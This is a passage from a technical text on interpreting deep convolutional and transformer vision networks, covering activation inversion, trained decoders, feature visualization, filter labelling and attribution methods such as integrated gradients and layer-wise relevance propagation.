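Compression predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues counted how many independent directions account for 98% of the variance in a layer's patches and divided this by the number of output channels. Four similar layers in successive blocks of ResNet50, each of which turns 1,152 numbers into 128, show the effect:

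| Block | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Trained weights made surprisingly little difference. The team replaced one layer's weights at a time with random ones and gave the layer the same inputs. Across 13 networks, four of them trained on smaller images, the trained weights preserved less than the random ones in 10. But the average difference was only 0.003 in ResNet50, and the largest was 0.10, in AlexNet. This comparison can't show whether training a whole network makes it lose more, because the inputs still came from trained earlier layers.

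These values measure how much of each layer's own input patches can be recovered, not how much of the original image. If one layer averages two pixels and the next passes the average on unchanged, the second layer has a recoverability of 1, even though the two pixel values can't be recovered from their average. A low value can also exaggerate the loss, because the decoder uses the outputs at only one position. When 3×3 filters move one pixel at a time, each input number belongs to nine overlapping patches, so the outputs at eight other positions also contain information about it. A value of 0.3 in the last layer therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the image is left.

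### Pictures from a trained decoder

One can train a second network, a decoder, to turn a layer's activations back into images without running a new search for each image. *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) uses such a decoder in a method called ClaDec. The method keeps the classifier fixed and trains the decoder to reproduce the original images as closely as possible. Details the classifier has discarded should come out blurred or altered.

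Blur can also come from a weak decoder. Schneider and Vlachos therefore train a reference network with the same architecture, but they train all of it to reproduce images. Only differences between the two reconstructions count as evidence about the classifier. For a small VGG that classifies pictures of clothes, the reconstruction errors were:

| Layer, counted from the end | Classifier | Reference |
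|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1.93 | 1.87 |
| 3rd | 4.56 | 3.63 |
| Last | 28.6 | 8.48 |

The last layer has only ten numbers in both networks, so the gap between them at that layer shows that ten numbers could hold much more of the picture than the classifier keeps. Handbags decoded from the classifier's last layer had typical handbag shapes but the wrong shades of grey. A sandal that the network misclassified already looked like a sneaker when decoded from the third layer from the end, which suggests that the mistake arose at or before that layer.

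A viewer can't tell from the reference whether a detail in the picture came from the layer. A decoder trained on handbags learns what handles usually look like and can add one to any handbag. It can also produce a compromise that matches no real image. If the pairs (2, 8) and (8, 2) are equally common and the layer keeps only the average of each pair, the decoder minimizes squared error by outputting (5, 5), which never occurs. Mahendran and Vedaldi warn of this "average pre-image".

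In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a decoder that recovered colours and rough outlines from the predicted class probabilities alone. Some of those colours may come from what the decoder learned about each class.

Newer decoders avoid the blur, which makes invented details harder to spot. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, use a diffusion model, an image generator that can produce many different pictures for the same activations. They ran the pictures through the classifier again and compared the new activations with the originals, where a cosine similarity of 1 is the best possible:

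| Activations given to the decoder | Cosine similarity | Original top class in new top five |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, last layer before averaging | 0.40 | 87% |
| ConvNeXt, last layer before averaging | 0.61 | 94% |
| ResNet50, averaged over the image | 0.09 | 47% |
| ConvNeXt, averaged over the image | 0.18 | 42% |

Pictures decoded from ConvNeXt's activations reproduced the original's colours and fine details, while those from ResNet50's often kept only the objects and their arrangement. Neukirch and colleagues think this reflects a real difference between the networks. The results for averaged activations are weaker evidence about the classifiers. Both networks compute their class scores from the averaged activations alone, so any picture whose averaged activations matched the original's would get the same top class. The decoder often failed to find such a picture, but its output still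 looked like a photograph.

Better training can't fully prevent invented details. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) study devices such as MRI scanners, where several images can fit one measurement. They prove that if a decoder's answers are realistic, fit the measurement and vary little, it will sometimes add small false details. For example, a decoder that always turns an average of 5 into (2, 8) gets that image exactly right but gets (8, 2) wrong. A layer's activations are also a measurement of the image, so the same reasoning should apply to them.

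### Reading a picture of a deep layer

When many images share one deep representation, no single image is the correct picture of it, and even the original photograph can mislead. For example, someone who sees the original photograph of the Dalmatian may expect a dog with different spots to produce different activations in the last stage of ResNet-50, but Badger's results suggest this could be wrong.

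Several pictures with the same activations are more informative than one, because the layer doesn't preserve whatever varies among them. Each picture must first pass the check that Neukirch and colleagues used, since a picture whose activations don't match is not evidence about the layer. Features that all the pictures share are weaker evidence of what the layer preserves, because the decoder may, for example, draw the same handle on every handbag regardless of the activations. The noise-like images of Feather and colleagues suggest that natural-looking pictures are only a small part of the set of images that produce the same activations in a deep layer.

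A picture also doesn't show what information the network uses. ConvNeXt's last layer preserves fine details of colour, but the rest of the network may ignore them, just as it can ignore a concept that a linear probe detects perfectly. These pictures describe a whole layer, and a single channel contains much less information, so even more images share its response.

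## Explaining single filters in deep layers

Many images can produce the same response in a single deep unit, so explanations of a unit usually focus on the images that produce its strongest responses. An affine unit is the easiest to explain this way because, under certain conditions, the image with the strongest response determines the unit's response to every other image.

### Searching for the strongest response

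Activation maximization creates a synthetic image that strongly activates a chosen unit. It starts from random noise. At each step, it calculates the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels and adjusts the pixels slightly along that gradient to increase the activation. The image produced after a few hundred steps is called a feature visualization. Inversion uses a similar search, but it matches the activations of a whole layer instead of maximizing the activation of one unit.

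An unrestricted search tends to end in strange, noise-like patterns. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, therefore fix the image's overall contrast and maximize

y(x) + α · log P(x)

where y(x) is the unit's activation, P(x) is the probability of the image according to a model of natural images, and α sets the balance between the two.

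For an affine unit, y(x) = a·x + b, the gradient is a at every image, so every step goes in the same direction. If the only restriction is that the image, measured from mid-grey, has length r, the search ends at

x* = r · a / ‖a‖,

which is the unit's pixel weights displayed as a picture. Take two pixels with weights 3 and 4, a constant of zero and a length of 5. The best image is (3, 4), with a response of 25. A user who knows this can recover the weights and predict a response of 15 to (5, 0) and of 0 to (4, −3).

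In a ReLU network, the gradient can change direction whenever a ReLU switches, so searches from different starting points can end at different peaks.

Even a single clear peak can mislead. Consider two units built from the earlier filter, which responds to a step from dark to bright in a strip five pixels wide. Unit A is the filter's weighted sum at columns 2 and 3 only, and unit B is the maximum of the weighted sums at all four positions. If both searches start from the same noise, and the largest step up in that noise lies between columns 2 and 3, they make the same changes and end at the same image, with column 2 dark and column 3 bright. A viewer would expect the response to disappear if the step moved one column to the right. Unit A's response does fall from 10 to 0, but unit B's stays at 10.

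Cadena and colleagues make this argument with two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. Simple cells respond to stripes in an exact position, while complex cells respond to the same stripes wherever the dark and bright bands fall. A realistic complex cell responds slightly more at one position than at the others, so activation maximization usually returns an image of the stripes at that position, even though the response stays above 80% of the maximum at every position. The image looks the same as a simple cell's, so it doesn't show that the complex cell also responds to the other positions.

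### Sets of images with similar responses

To find such invariances, Cadena and colleagues search for a whole batch of images at once and add a third term to the objective, λ times the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. They raise λ until the average activation is about to fall below 90% of its maximum. The images then spread out over whatever the unit ignores. (Maximizing the average distance would not work as well, because the images could gather in two distant clusters.)

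They applied this to the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-19. For each of its 256 units, they could make the images at least twice as different, and for some units up to 100 times as different, while losing at most 10% of the activation. Units in a network with random weights allowed much less variation, so training produces most of this invariance. One unit responded to a dark grid at any position and angle. Another responded to circles of varying size and colour, but only in a particular place. A single picture can therefore be a poor description of a unit well before the deepest layers. The invariance also depends on the architecture, since the corresponding layers of ResNet-50 were far less invariant to position.

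Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, study the same problem through level sets. A level set contains all the images that produce a given response, like a contour line on a map. For an affine unit, the level sets are flat and parallel. In one recording from a monkey's visual cortex, the images along a loop at 80% of the maximum response showed a round object in changing hues, so the object's colour had little effect on the neuron's response. Many other level sets could not be described so simply.

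To compare layers, Wang and Ponce used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, which are images altered to fool a classifier. They examined 60 units in each of six layers, using images from a generator. For each unit they found a peak and then searched for images with a certain weaker response, some searches starting from the peak and others from random images. Two ratios describe the result:

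| Ratio | What a high value means | Middle layers | Deepest layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest image found from a random start, relative to the farthest found from the peak | The peaks are separate | 1.5 to 1.6 | Higher |
| Farthest image found from the peak, relative to the nearest | The peak is much steeper in some directions than in others | High | About 1.8 in the last layer before the class scores |

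Units in the middle layers have long peaks joined by ridges, while deep units have rounder, more isolated peaks. A deep unit's response falls at a similar rate whichever way the image changes from a peak, so a picture of one peak is a better guide to how the unit responds to similar images. Because the peaks are more isolated, the picture is a worse guide to the other images that activate the unit. Isolated peaks also make deep units strongly non-affine, since an affine unit has none.

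The result depends on thorough searches. If a search from a peak gets stuck partway along a ridge, two connected peaks will look separate. The result also comes from one adversarially trained network, and Wang and Ponce looked only at images their generator can produce.

### How much the strongest responses matter

Photographs with strong responses have a similar limitation. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet-50, one channel responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, give this example and measure how much of a channel's effect on the network comes from its strongest responses. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how much the accuracy and the loss changed, in either direction, for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows the share of the total change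 that comes from the images with the highest activations:

| Images | First convolution | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 15% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 59% | 62% | 77% | 85% |

Strong responses matter more in deep layers than in early ones. The top 100 images have about ten times the effect of average images in stage 4, but only 1.6 times in the first convolution. Explanations based on a few examples should therefore capture more of what a channel does in deep layers, but even there the top 100 images account for only 2% of its effect.

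### Visualizations and photographs inside the network

A feature visualization should help a user predict how a network processes photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* tests whether visualizations and photographs activate the network in similar ways. The researchers used the class units in the last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, because the class each unit should detect is known. They made ten visualizations for each of ten classes, ran them through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs. They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the typical similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes.

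The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the layers where it was close to 0, the activations for a visualization of "cat" differed from those for photographs of cats about as much as the activations for photographs of airplanes did. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a useful picture can have unusual edges or colours, but the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects.

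The researchers also checked whether any unfamiliar image would do this, using photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, two of these photographs showing the same kind of thing produced more similar activations than a visualization and a photograph of the same ImageNet class did.

Such different activations probably mean that different ReLUs are on, in which case the pixel weights at the visualization do not apply to photographs. This matters only because the network is nonlinear. An affine unit could fail the check and still have a perfect visualization. In the earlier example, two pixels receive the same stray light, and the unit subtracts the second from the first. Its best image has a bright first pixel and a dark second one. This combination never occurs when there is a lot of stray light, but the weights in the picture still predict the unit's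 response to every real image.

A visualization that passes the check can also be unreliable. If all the cows in the training data stand on grass and a unit detects only the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass but mislead the viewer about what the unit detects. Anyone who controls a network can alter it to make its visualizations misleading while it classifies photographs almost exactly as before.

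### What the extremes of a function can reveal

The same paper also examines what a perfect visualization could guarantee. Suppose every pixel lies between 0 and 1, and a user is given an image that produces the unit's highest possible response, an image that produces its lowest, and the values of both responses. The user then has to predict the unit's response to a new image. Guessing the midpoint of the two values is never wrong by more than half the difference between them. For most kinds of function, no method can guarantee a smaller error.

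Suppose one unit computes ReLU(2x − 1) and another computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x), where x is a single pixel between 0 and 1. Both have their lowest response, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. But at x = ½, the first responds with 0 and the second with 1. A user who knows only the lowest and highest responses and where they occur can't tell which unit it is, so any guess of the response at x = ½ will be wrong by at least ½ for one of them.

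The paper proves similar results for a range of function classes:

| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict its response? | Can the user predict whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimizes the average error on some data | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
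| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
| It is monotonic (it only rises or only falls as pixels get brighter) | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It is affine, with more than one pixel | No | No |
| It is affine, with one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means there is no guarantee, even for approximate predictions, though the user may still guess right for a particular unit. ReLU units belong in the piecewise affine row. The row for affine functions of several pixels is more surprising.

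On images with two pixels, the functions x₂ and 1 − x₁ are both exactly affine. Both are 0 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), so those two images can serve as the minimum and maximum for both functions. At (1, 1), however, x₂ is 1 and 1 − x₁ is 0, so they differ by the full range.

The problem remains even when each function has only one maximum. The function x₂ also reaches its maximum at other images, so a visualization could have shown one of those, but mixing the two functions slightly removes such ties. The functions 0.99x₂ + 0.01(1 − x₁) and 0.01x₂ + 0.99(1 − x₁) both have their only minimum at (1, 0) and their only maximum at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) their values are 0.99 and 0.01, respectively.

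The problem comes from limiting each pixel separately. The search then sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0, so the picture shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Linearity alone therefore doesn't make a visualization reliable. Limiting overall contrast instead, as in the example with weights 3 and 4, makes the best image proportional to the weights, so the two functions get different pictures. According to the paper, restrictions of this kind could make predictions for affine functions reliable. They would not do so for piecewise affine functions in general, because the weights at the peak may not apply elsewhere.

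These are worst cases. The functions in the proofs are simple enough for a network to learn, but researchers don't yet know how often training produces misleading units of this kind.

### Experiments with people

People can often learn something from visualizations. In a 2021 experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants saw synthetic images for a unit's highest and lowest activations and then chose which of two photographs activated it strongly. They did better than chance. Their task was easier than the one in the theorems, because one photograph came from the top of the unit's range and the other from the bottom.

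However, participants predicted the unit's behaviour more accurately after studying photographs that produced strong and weak responses than after studying synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same in a second 2021 study. *Don't trust your eyes* suggests that this is because the network processes visualizations so differently from photographs.

The accuracy in such experiments makes units seem more interpretable than they are. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the most strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants should have scored 50%:

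| Network | Accuracy in the original study | Accuracy with uninformative images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points |

Participants could still see the images with the weakest responses, so they could rule out one of the two choices without knowing what the unit detects. When this baseline is subtracted, the transformer scores higher than the convolutional network.

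Colin and colleagues therefore designed a task that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heat maps for a feature, and then clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new photograph. Across six vision transformers, median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, which learned without labels, to 86 for a transformer trained to predict class labels, where 50 is chance. Participants were nevertheless most confident about DINOv2's features when describing them in words.

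In a study of six networks, those whose features activated in small, concentrated areas had more interpretable features (rank correlation 0.91), but those that classified images better did not. Six networks are too few to say much about the cause. The study covers only the final representation of each network, so it can't show whether interpretability changes with depth. It also examines directions found by sparse autoencoders rather than single units.

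### Whether more linear units are easier to interpret

If simple functions are easier to predict from their maxima, people should find units easier to interpret when the units are more linear. *Don't trust your eyes* tests this on 84 units of Inception-V1, with scores from an experiment in which people used visualizations to predict each unit's responses.

For each unit, the researchers started from the 20 photographs that activated it most strongly and ran activation maximization for 512 steps. They measured the angle between the gradients at consecutive steps and averaged it over the photographs. For an affine unit, this angle is zero because the gradient is constant.

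Units with smaller angles over the first steps had better human scores, with a Spearman correlation of −0.36 (p = .001). The correlation weakened as the researchers included more of the path. A global measure, the distance between the path and a straight line from its first image to its last, was uncorrelated with the scores (0.02, p = .86).

This difference makes some sense because the first steps are still close to real photographs, which are what people had to make predictions about. Later steps move into regions that photographs may never reach, so a bend in the path there should matter less. If this is right, a unit is easier for people to predict when it behaves almost linearly around photographs, even if it is very nonlinear elsewhere. But the correlation is modest and appears for only one of the two measures, and the researchers call the evidence very preliminary. It also doesn't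 show that making a unit more linear would make it easier to interpret.

### Labels for filters

A label such as "snow" is much quicker to use than a grid of pictures. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the first well-known method for assigning labels automatically. It uses more than 60,000 images annotated with objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts. For each filter, it marks the places where the activation is in the top 0.5%, and measures how well they overlap with each annotated concept. The score is the area that the marked places and the concept share, divided by the total area they cover together. If the marked places cover 30 pixels, a dog covers 50 and they share 20, the score is 20/60, or 0.33.

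One filter is rarely the best detector of a concept, however. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, trained a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer to detect each concept, which is similar to finding a concept activation vector. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter in AlexNet:

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
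|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark where the concept is | 92% | 87% | 84% | 82% | 76% |
| Decide whether the image contains it | 88% | 90% | 85% | 88% | 88% |

The combinations failed mostly on concepts with few training examples or on very small objects, which are hard to locate in the coarse grids of deep layers. So the fall in the first row doesn't mean that single filters become sufficient in those layers. Filters also respond to more than one concept. One filter in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so naming it after any one of these animals would be misleading.

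Oikarinen and Weng allow for this by describing a unit with a weighted sum of concepts. The formula for the channel that responds to snow and dogs begins

2.78 · snowmobile + 2.60 · ski + 1.97 · sled + …

where each word stands for the probability that the image contains that concept. In one version of the method, human labels provide these probabilities, and in the other SigLIP does, a model that matches images with text. Earlier methods described only the channel's strongest responses and missed the dogs.

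To test a description, a second SigLIP model uses it to predict the unit's activations on new images. This is close to the definition of a reliable explanation, with a model in place of the user. The average correlation between predicted and real activations in ResNet-50 was:

| Stage | Network Dissection | Weighted sum, human labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
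| 2 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

By this measure, deep units are the easiest to describe. Part of the trend comes from the test, because the model predicts one number for the whole image and doesn't predict where in it a unit should activate. Location matters more in early layers. Even in stage 4, a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variance. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the channels' real activations with predicted ones, the descriptions scored 0.07, where 0 is no better than always using the channel's average and 1 is perfect. They suspect that many units have no short description.

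*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), the newest method, searches for better labels over several rounds. In each round, a language model proposes a label and an image generator produces pictures of it. The method measures how strongly the pictures activate the unit, and the language model uses this score to propose a better label. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, the method selects the highest-scoring label. About a quarter of the selected labels were not in the initial vocabulary.

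The table shows the results for the deepest layers of six networks. The AUC is the probability that a picture generated from the label activates the unit more than a comparison image does, so 0.5 is chance. The correlation is between a unit's activations on real images and SigLIP's scores for how well its label matches those images.

| Network and training data | AUC, LINE | AUC, best earlier method | Correlation, LINE |
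|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| DINOv3, its own dataset | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

In the earlier layers, LINE was the only method whose average AUC stayed above 0.8 everywhere, including the first stage. Its search starts from the names of ImageNet classes, which are poorly suited to describing layers that respond mainly to colours and textures. The later rounds seem to make up for this.

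The AUC and the correlation can differ so much because a high AUC means that the label names something that activates the unit, whereas the correlation also depends on everything else that activates it. For example, one unit in ResNet-50 has the label "geyser" with an AUC of 0.99. Generated pictures of geysers activate it at 3.77 on average and pictures of oxygen masks at 2.90, both higher than its activation on 99% of real images. A user who knows only the label would not expect the unit to respond to oxygen masks. The correlations are not comparable with those of Oikarinen and Weng, who converted SigLIP's output into probabilities and used several concepts per unit.

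The AUC may also favour LINE, because the benchmark uses the same image generator as LINE. With a different generator, LINE's AUC fell but stayed above that of the earlier methods. Editing photographs provides separate evidence for some labels. When Zaigrajew and colleagues removed only the steam train from a photograph, the activation of the unit labelled "steam train" dropped almost to zero. In other cases, the editing failed to remove the object or left artefacts, which makes those results hard to interpret.

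### What a label leaves out

Labels can work better in deep layers, even though the map from the image to the filter's response becomes more nonlinear, because a label relates the response to a concept rather than to pixels. A concept such as "snow" is itself a complicated function of the pixels, but a viewer can recognize snow without being able to write down that function. The viewer can therefore use the label without knowing how the network computes the response.

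In the earlier XOR example, the label "exactly one bright pixel" correctly predicts the output for all four black-and-white images, but no fixed set of pixel weights corresponds to that label.

Different computations can also have the same label. The network in that example computes the response as

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and another network could compute it as

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

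They agree on all four images, so any test using only those images would give them the same label and the same perfect score. But on a grey image with both pixels at ½, the first responds with 1 and the second with 0.

Two filters in a deep layer can activate on the same images for different reasons. Two filters labelled "snow" may both activate on every snowy photograph in a test set, one because of white ground and the other because of bare trees and a pale sky. They would respond differently to a husky on white sand. An auditor has to trace a filter's response to a particular photograph back through the layers to find out which pixels produced it.

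## Tracing a deep unit back to the pixels

Attribution methods were mostly designed to explain class scores, but they work for any unit if we replace the score with the unit's response, u(x). Some methods use the gradient of u, which tends to be noisier for deeper units. Others use different rules in place of the gradient. These produce cleaner maps, but the maps may not reflect which unit is being explained.

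### What a gradient leaves out

The gradient of u at an image gives the unit's pixel weights there. These weights are exact within the image's linear region but may not hold outside it. If an affine unit has no constant term, multiplying each weight by its pixel's value gives that pixel's exact contribution to the response. Many attribution methods start from this product, called gradient × input.

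A unit with a single pixel is enough to show the problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function

u(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the pixel gets no credit, even though moving from 0 to 2 raised u by 1. The gradient correctly predicts that a small change at x = 2 has no effect, but it doesn't explain why the response is 1 instead of 0. Similarly, if a photograph contains far more snow than a snow detector needs, the gradient may be close to zero on all the snowy pixels.

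### Integrated gradients and their baseline

To avoid this, Sundararajan and colleagues start from a baseline image x′, fade gradually to x, and average the gradient along the way. For pixel i, the method, integrated gradients, gives

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂u(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the one-pixel unit and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 during the first half of the fade and 0 during the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole increase. In general, the attributions add up to u(x) − u(x′). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that this property, called completeness, lets us read each attribution as a share of the change in the output.

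The attributions now also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 the same pixel gets 0.5, and with a baseline of 1 it gets 0, because each attribution is relative to the response at a different baseline. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. Every black pixel then gets a score of zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so a map for a unit that detects a husky's dark markings would omit the darkest of them.

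Even the way a file stores brightness can change an attribution. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, took a network for handwritten digits with pixels between 0 and 1, subtracted 1 from every pixel, and adjusted the first layer's constants so that all outputs stayed the same. The gradients also stayed the same, but gradient × input changed, as did integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. In the one-pixel example, the same shift turns the image x = 2 into 1, and a baseline of 0 now represents the old x = 1, where u had already reached its maximum. The integrated-gradients attribution therefore falls from 1 to 0. Using the darkest pixel value as the baseline avoids this problem only if the shift is the same for every pixel.

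Integrated gradients also depend on the path chosen from the baseline to the image. Suppose a unit responds with the smaller of two pixels, and the image changes from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along a straight line, the first pixel is always the smaller one, so it gets all the credit. If we instead change one pixel at a time and average over both orders, each pixel gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable pixels alike. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such uniqueness results fix the type of method in advance, so integrated gradients still rest on assumptions.

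### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient varies from one input to the next in networks with random weights. They built networks with a single input and 200 ReLUs per layer, and calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next.

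They also derived how fast the correlation between gradients falls with depth. A gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network on which every ReLU is on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. A typical image turns on half of a layer's ReLUs, and a second typical image turns on only half of those same ReLUs. After L layers, the two images share only 1 in 2ᴸ of their active paths, and the correlation between their gradients is 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

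Residual connections slow the decline because a path can also take the shortcut, which is the same for both images. In each block, the shortcut adds 1 to both the variance and the covariance of the gradient, while the ReLUs add 1 to the variance and ½ to the covariance. The correlation is multiplied by (1 + ½)/(1 + 1) = ¾ in each block, which leaves 0.06 after ten blocks. Batch normalization makes the decline much slower, so that the correlation after L layers is roughly 1/√L. A 100-layer residual network with batch normalization has a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if each block's output is scaled down to a tenth before the addition.

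The theorem compares typical pairs of images, which are usually quite different, so the evidence about nearby inputs comes from the experiment with a single input. The assumption about which ReLUs are on best fits networks with batch normalization. Without batch normalization, many ReLUs in deep layers are always on or always off, so they don't make gradients differ between images.

Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In the plain networks, the similarities between the gradients of different images quickly disappeared with depth, whereas in the residual networks they were still visible at 50 layers. But all these networks were untrained, and the researchers expect training to reduce the shattering. Gradient maps of trained networks are still noisy. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*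 (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) found the gradient maps of a trained VGG-16 much harder to read than the maps of two competing methods. It is unclear how much of this noise is shattering.

### Curvature and the stability of a map

Two photographs can look alike and produce the same response but have very different attribution maps. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) relates this to the shape of the level set, the surface formed by all images with the same response. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. An affine unit has flat level sets, so its gradient never changes direction. For a two-pixel image whose level set is a circle of radius r, moving a distance d along the circle turns the gradient by d/r radians, so the attributions change faster when the curve is tighter.

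Let n(p) be the direction of the gradient at an image p, scaled to length 1, and let q be a nearby image with the same response. The theorem states that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q),

where λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood and d is the shortest distance along the surface. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the formula sets no limit. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth version,

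softplus(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)) / β,

and prove that |λ| is then at most β times a constant that depends on the weights.

For u = x₂ + softplus(x₁), how far the gradient turns as x₁ rises from −0.1 to 0.1 depends on β. When β is 100, softplus is almost a ReLU, so the weight of x₁ jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 and the gradient turns by 45 degrees. When β is 1, the weight rises only from 0.475 to 0.525 and the gradient turns by about 2 degrees.

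The theorem limits how much a map can change but does not predict how much it will, and its formula does not include depth. A deeper network could have a larger constant, or a more crumpled surface on which two similar images are far apart, but it need not have either, since extra layers can also cancel kinks.

The result suggests calculating attributions on a copy of the network smoothed with softplus, with β around 1. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this made maps more stable for all the methods they tested. An older method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. For a network with a single ReLU, softplus and SmoothGrad are equivalent if the noise has the right distribution, but softplus needs one pass through the network where SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. However, the softplus map describes the smoothed network, not the original. Next to a kink,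 it blends two sets of pixel weights, while the real unit uses one or the other.

### Passing relevance down layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids the gradient of the whole network. It starts with the unit's response as a quantity of "relevance" and distributes it among the units in the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule, LRP-0, shares out the relevance Rⱼ of unit j in proportion to what each lower unit i contributed:

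Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is its weight in unit j. In a ReLU network without constants, this gives the same result as gradient × input.

The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions almost cancel, as Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, explain. If two inputs contribute 6 and −5.9 and the constant is 1, the response is 1.1. Dividing by the sum of the contributions, 0.1, gives the inputs relevances of 66 and −64.9. Several variants reduce this effect. The table applies them to a unit with activations of 2 and 1 below it, weights of 3 and −4, and no constant, so its response is 6 − 4 = 2:

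| Rule | Change to LRP-0 | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | None | 6 | −4 |
| LRP-ε, with ε = 0.5 | Adds ε to the sum before dividing | 4.8 | −3.2 |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 1 | Adds γ times the weight to each positive weight | 3 | −1 |
| LRP-α2β1 | Shares out twice the relevance among positive contributions and subtracts it once among negative ones | 4 | −2 |
| LRP-α1β0, or z⁺ | Uses only positive contributions | 2 | 0 |

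All except LRP-ε conserve relevance here, so the two scores add up to the response.

Deep Taylor decomposition gives a justification for the z⁺ rule. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) look for a root point, a nearby input at which the response is zero, and multiply the difference between the input and the root point by the weights. Finding a good root point for a whole network is difficult, so they find one for each unit separately. In the example, they would reduce the positively weighted input to 4/3, where the response is zero. The first input then gets 3 · (2 − 4/3) = 2 and the second gets 0, as in the last row of the table.

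They show that under certain conditions the resulting scores are never negative and add up to the output. These properties do not guarantee a good map because, as they note, a method that always gives all the relevance to the first pixel has both.

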